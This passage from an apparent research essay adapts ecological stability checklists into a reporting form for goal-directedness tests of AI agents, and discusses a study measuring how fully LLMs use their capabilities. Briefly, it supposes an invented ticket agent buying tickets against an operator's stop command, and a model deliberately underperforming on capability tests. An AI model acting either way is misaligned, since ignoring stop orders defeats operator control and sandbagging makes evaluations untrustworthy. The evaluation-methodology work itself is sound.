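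For organisms, survival is a second possible basis for choosing a target, because whether a cell survives depends on what it does. López-Díaz and Gershenson would let this determine the target, although the investigator still has to propose a boundary and a timescale. Current AI agents lack this basis, so the case for one target over another rests mainly on prediction, and two targets that have always coincided predict equally well. The disagreement matters little in practice for a crow or a pebble, because most reasonable choices would probably lead to the same verdict. It matters more for a language-model agent, which can pass the test with one target and fail with another that seems just as reasonable.

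## How to state a verdict so that others can check it

Two teams that reach opposite verdicts about an AI agent may simply have run different tests, and readers can tell only if both teams state their inputs. Ecologists have had the same problem for decades with claims that an ecosystem is stable, and two of their proposals apply to goal-directedness with few changes.

### Resilience of what, to what?

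Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 different concepts of stability. They concluded that the general term was "so ambiguous as to be useless" and suggested three narrower ones: constancy (staying essentially unchanged), resilience (returning to a reference state after a temporary disturbance) and persistence (lasting through time). They also proposed a checklist of six features that define the situation to which a claim applies:

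1. the variable of interest;
2. the level of description;
3. the reference state;
4. the disturbance;
5. the spatial scale;
6. the temporal scale.

Suppose a lake half dries out in a drought, and two years later it has as many fish as before, but of different species. An ecologist who counts fish will call the lake stable, while one who lists species won't, even though they agree about which fish are in it. Grimm and Wissel warned against inferring that a whole system is stable from one property in one situation.

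Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, asked researchers to state the resilience "of what to what". For lakes in North American farming country, they considered the resilience of clear water to a sudden rise in phosphorus, which rain washes off fertilized fields. Phosphorus feeds algae, and above some threshold the lake turns murky and stays that way. In their model, resilience is the distance between the lake's normal phosphorus level and that threshold. Murky water can be resilient too, so a reader who learns only that a lake is resilient can't tell whether its water is clear.

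Carpenter and colleagues' second example was sheep country in New South Wales. Shrubs spread across the pasture and left less grass for the sheep, and falling wool prices forced many farmers off the land. Others switched to goats, which eat shrubs as well as grass. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the region is probably resilient in livestock farming, as opposed to wool production, so the verdict depends on which of the two is the target.

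A verdict also depends on the period and area observed. Iron axes helped early farming societies survive by letting them clear more forest, until so little forest remained that the soil lost its fertility. A region may survive a drought only because the rest of the state sends supplies, and an observer who studies only that region could miss this. Carpenter and colleagues also distinguish resilience from resistance, the force needed to displace a system by a given amount. A heavy ball and a light ball in the same valley have the same basin of attraction, but the same kick moves the light one further. An observer should therefore say whether a perturbation is a kick of fixed strength or a displacement of fixed size.

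Ecologists have taken up these proposals only in part. Scopus, a database of academic publications, lists 2,705 citations of Carpenter and colleagues. Yet Donohue, Hillebrand and colleagues (2016) surveyed seven leading journals in *Navigating the complexity of ecological stability* and found 354 papers that measured stability. Of these, 93% of the theoretical papers and 85% of the others still examined only one aspect of it. About four in five considered only one aspect of the disturbance. Theorists mostly asked whether a system returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, a question that only 4% of empirical studies addressed.

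These figures don't show how many papers left the checklist's features unstated, because a study of one disturbance can describe it fully. But Donohue and colleagues give an example of a claim with missing features. Other researchers had argued that the rate of extinctions has crossed a "planetary boundary" beyond which catastrophic change must follow, and Donohue and colleagues object that the area and period are unclear.

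Some later work does state the features. *Ecological Stability Properties of Microbial Communities Assessed by Flow Cytometry* requires each experiment to define its own disturbance, spatial scale and temporal scale. *Fundamentals of Microbial Community Resistance and Resilience* refers readers to Grimm and Wissel's survey of definitions but adopts an older definition, in which resilience is the speed of return. Herrando-Pérez (2014) suggests that reforms of terminology fail because any ecologist may disagree with them, many ignore the older literature, and a fashionable new term can make a study look more important. A reporting standard for goal-directedness would probably face the same obstacles.

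### A form with seven entries

The form below adapts the ecological checklist to the perturbation test and adds the operator's place, a pass mark and a comparison baseline. The example is an invented agent that buys train tickets.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The language model (with its version and date), its memory and its browser are the system; the ticket website is outside |
| Operator's place | Sets the target and may change it during a run |
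| Target set | The requested ticket for at most £100 or, after a stop command, no purchase |
| Perturbation distribution | Train sold out, 50%; website fails for a minute, 30%; operator says "stop", 20%; one per run |
| Time limit | 30 minutes |
| Pass mark | 0.9 |
| Comparison baseline | The same agent in undisturbed runs |

Suppose the agent succeeds in 95% of the runs with a sold-out train, 90% of those with a failing website and 60% of those with a stop command. Its score is

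$$R = 0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.865$$

and the verdict is no. An observer who wanted a yes could lower the pass mark to 0.85 after seeing this result. Or the observer could decide that the stop commands were never a fair test and leave them out, which raises the score to 0.93. Either change might sound reasonable to a reader who didn't know when the observer made it.

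If the report omits the operator's place, a reader may take the 60% to mean that the agent gives up easily, when it bought a ticket against orders in the other 40% of those runs. If the report omits the boundary, someone who repeats the test with a newer version of the model, or without the memory, may get a different score and not know why. An observer who draws the boundary after the test can also move a faulty browser out of the system and blame the environment for the failures.

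A target chosen after the test can fit any results, as with the billiard balls, but even a target fixed in advance is useless if every possible result would meet it. *Methods and metaphors in community ecology* recommends suspicion of any definition that turns a seemingly important empirical question into one we can settle without looking. That rule would exclude the target "either buys a ticket or doesn't".

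An observer who has seen the results can also set the time limit just after the slowest success. The report should give a separate score for each kind of perturbation, so that readers can apply their own weights. It should also give the number of runs. If the 0.865 came from 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.93. That range includes the pass mark, so the observer should report that the test was inconclusive.

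Without a baseline, readers can't tell how much of the failure the perturbations caused. If the ticket agent succeeds in 88% of undisturbed runs, the perturbations barely lowered its success rate, and it fails mostly because it has trouble buying tickets even when undisturbed. Ecologists use undisturbed controls for the same reason. *Resistance and Resilience of Species Composition*, a study of a meadow, explains that controls separate the effect of a disturbance from changes that would have happened anyway.

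Comparisons with other baselines, such as the shortest path, which Arghal and colleagues used, or blind guessing, which maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) uses, measure different things. A MEG score should also be reported with its maximum, because MacDermott and colleagues show that the maximum grows with the number of decisions. The maximum is 0.69 nats for one choice between left and right, and 6.9 nats for ten.

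Trying many versions of a test and reporting one of them is riskier than any single late change. If an agent has a 10% chance of passing each of 20 versions by luck, and the versions are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

Different versions of a test usually share much of their data, so the actual figure would be lower. An observer can avoid the problem by publishing the completed form before the first run and labelling anything tried later as exploratory.

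### Separating inability from lack of pursuit

A low score on a correctly completed form can still have two explanations. The agent may not be able to reach the target, or it may be able to but not use its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness so as to separate these. They first measure what a model can do on small tasks, calculate how well it would do on a larger task if it used those capabilities fully, and compare this with how well it actually does:

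$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{capable}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

$V_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $V_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of acting at random, and $V_{\text{capable}}$ is the best average result possible with the model's capabilities. GD is 1 if the model makes full use of its capabilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. A value above 1 means the researchers have misjudged the capabilities.

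For example, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 9, 8 and 6 centimetres high. The best tower is 17 centimetres high, and a random pair averages 15.33. Suppose tests of its measuring ability suggest that the first model should find the best pair 95% of the time and otherwise choose the 9 and the 6, which gives an average of 16.9. In fact it finds the best pair only 80% of the time and averages 16.6, so

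$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{16.6 - 15.33}{16.9 - 15.33} \approx 0.81$$

A second model measures badly. It finds the best pair 70% of the time, which is also the rate it would reach at full effort. Its towers average 16.4 centimetres, lower than the first model's, but its GD is 1. An observer who looked only at success would rank the first model higher, although its GD is lower.

Everitt and colleagues simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model could measure any block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With one reading each, a model would mistake an 8.5-centimetre block for the taller of a pair with a 9-centimetre one about a third of the time. With nine readings each, it would do so about one time in nine. There were four main tasks:

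| Task | What the model had to do | Capabilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the highest two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | The same, but also build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
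| Combined | The same, but with unknown heights | All of the above |

In Plan and Execute, each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status message had a 20% chance of arriving with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations to calculate the expected result for Information Gathering. Each simulation took block heights from the actual runs and added an error to each, drawn from the errors the model had made when its only task was to estimate a height. It then chose the two blocks with the highest estimates and recorded their true combined height. For the two-tower tasks, the simulation generated as many arrangements as the model had listed. It added the model's typical evaluation errors, picked the best arrangement, and then moved blocks to the wrong tower as often as the model did when selecting or building.

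Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task and three, four or five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, but the confidence intervals were too wide to be sure.

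All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings above 10 centimetres, although no block was that high. It wrote that it should probably measure again, added "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor tower. In another run, the same model measured the two leading blocks four times each and the other two once each, and it built the highest tower possible. Taking fewer measurements can be efficient, since the exact height of an obviously short block doesn't matter. But most models also built worse towers than they could have.

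Long conversations can impair a model's performance, so the researchers also led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception. Gemini 2.0 Flash also built higher towers when the prompt told it to "really go for it" and lower ones when the prompt said the answer didn't matter. A change of tone shouldn't give a model a new ability, so this result fits a failure to pursue the goal better than an inability to reach it. However, the researchers reported it for only one model and one task. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than its capabilities allowed.

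The method depends on the small tasks revealing everything a model can do. If a model is careless in those tasks too, the researchers will underestimate its capabilities and overestimate its GD. If the first model in the tower example had found the best pair only 80% of the time in the capability tests as well, its GD would have been 1. A model that deliberately did badly in those tests would also have its GD overestimated.

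GD also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. A model with a low GD may therefore be pursuing another goal effectively.

Rajcic and Søgaard think the method could in theory handle cases where ability and pursuit are hard to tell apart. They imagine a stone in place of the mouse, and a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. In both cases the actual, random and best possible results are the same, so GD is zero divided by zero. That seems right, because nothing in either case could show whether the stone or the mouse was trying.

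### The main finding in the form

The finding that most models aren't fully goal-directed came out most clearly on the tasks that involved measuring. Here is the form for Information Gathering:

| Entry | Information Gathering | Stated or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A language model without an elaborate scaffold; the simulated blocks are outside | First part stated, second inferred |
| Operator's place | The prompt sets the goal, and nobody intervenes during a run | First part stated, second inferred |
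| Target set | The highest possible two-block tower, with partial credit for height | Stated |
| Perturbation distribution | Random block heights and measurement errors; no interference with actions | First part stated, second inferred |
| Time limit | Usually about 100 steps; longer runs left out | Stated, but approximate |
| Pass mark | A GD of 1, allowing for the confidence interval | Inferred from "fully goal-directed" |
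| Comparison baseline | Two random blocks, and a simulated agent with the model's capabilities | Stated |

The researchers left out runs that exceeded the time limit instead of counting them as failures. They say such runs were rare for the larger models and occasional for the smaller ones. If 27 of 30 runs finished in time with an average GD of 0.9, counting the other 3 as no better than chance would lower the average to 0.81.

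The perturbation entry shows that this was barely a perturbation test, because the measurement errors were there from the start and nothing knocked the model off course. Plan and Execute was much closer to a perturbation test, because random actions replaced some of the model's own. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD on that task. Plan and Execute is therefore better evidence than the headline finding of whether those two models recover from disturbances.

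The researchers also revised their prompts and capability tests during the study, partly to make sure that the models understood the tasks. In the two-tower tasks, they had to hint that a model's first arrangement might not be the best. Such revisions are sensible when developing a new method, but someone repeating the study should use the final prompts unchanged.

### Agreement across choices

An observer can see how much the verdict depends on the form's entries by changing them one at a time. The ticket agent, for example, might need more than ten minutes to deal with some of the sold-out trains.

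| Change | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 | no |
| Stop commands are 5% of the perturbations instead of 20% | 0.915 | yes |
| Operator counts as an obstacle, so buying the ticket after "stop" is a success | 0.825 | no |
| Time limit of ten minutes | 0.79 | no |
| Pass mark of 0.85 | 0.865 | yes |

The observer should also report where the verdict changes. Here the agent passes if stop commands make up less than about 9% of the perturbations. That threshold is more useful than a yes or no to a company that knows how often its staff interrupt the agent.

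Changing one entry at a time can miss combinations. An agent with a timetable saved in its notes may cope when the website fails, and it may cope with losing the notes by looking up the timetable again, but it may fail when both happen at once. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since five options for each of seven entries give 78,125 combinations. Observers can test a random sample, plus any combinations they have a specific reason to worry about.

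A verdict deserves more confidence if it survives many changes, especially when the tests could not all be wrong for the same reason. The philosopher William Wimsatt called a result robust if independent methods agree on it. Three thermometers that show the same temperature are good evidence, unless they all came from a batch that reads two degrees too high.

Everitt and colleagues found some agreement of this kind. Ranking the models by goal-directedness gave roughly the same order on all four tasks. They also tried two measures that don't require an estimate of capabilities. In one, a tower of 15 blocks fell while a model was building it, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. In the other, they counted how many measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a height. Both gave a similar order, which the researchers take as evidence that goal-directedness belongs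 to the model rather than to the task.

The agreement is weaker than six separate results would suggest. All six tests used blocks, and three of the four main tasks relied on the same tests of how well a model lists and evaluates arrangements, so an error in those tests would affect all three. The Gemini models, three of the eight, didn't fit the pattern in the falling-tower test. The number of measurements fitted the pattern only when the researchers used the median, and the average showed much less of a trend. They had a good reason to use the median, because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement. Everitt and colleagues say hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains would be ideal.

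Arghal and colleagues offer a more independent check because they also looked inside the model. They trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations and recovered rough maps of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with these maps. Such a map can help distinguish inability from lack of pursuit. If a model walks away from the goal but towards where its map puts the goal, it is probably mistaken about the goal's location. A probe can also fail, but usually for different reasons than a count of completed mazes.

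An observer who checks a verdict across different choices still has to decide which choices to try. They could test 19 time limits between 20 and 38 minutes and one alternative place for the operator, and report that the verdict held in 19 out of 20 cases. Grouping the results by entry would expose this, but someone has to choose the groups and decide which options in each are reasonable.

The list also includes only perturbations that somebody thought of. IWMI, a research institute for water management, makes this point about resilience "of a specific function to a specific disturbance", and doubts that anyone can identify every relevant disturbance in advance. The ticket agent might pass all the versions above and still fail during a rail strike.
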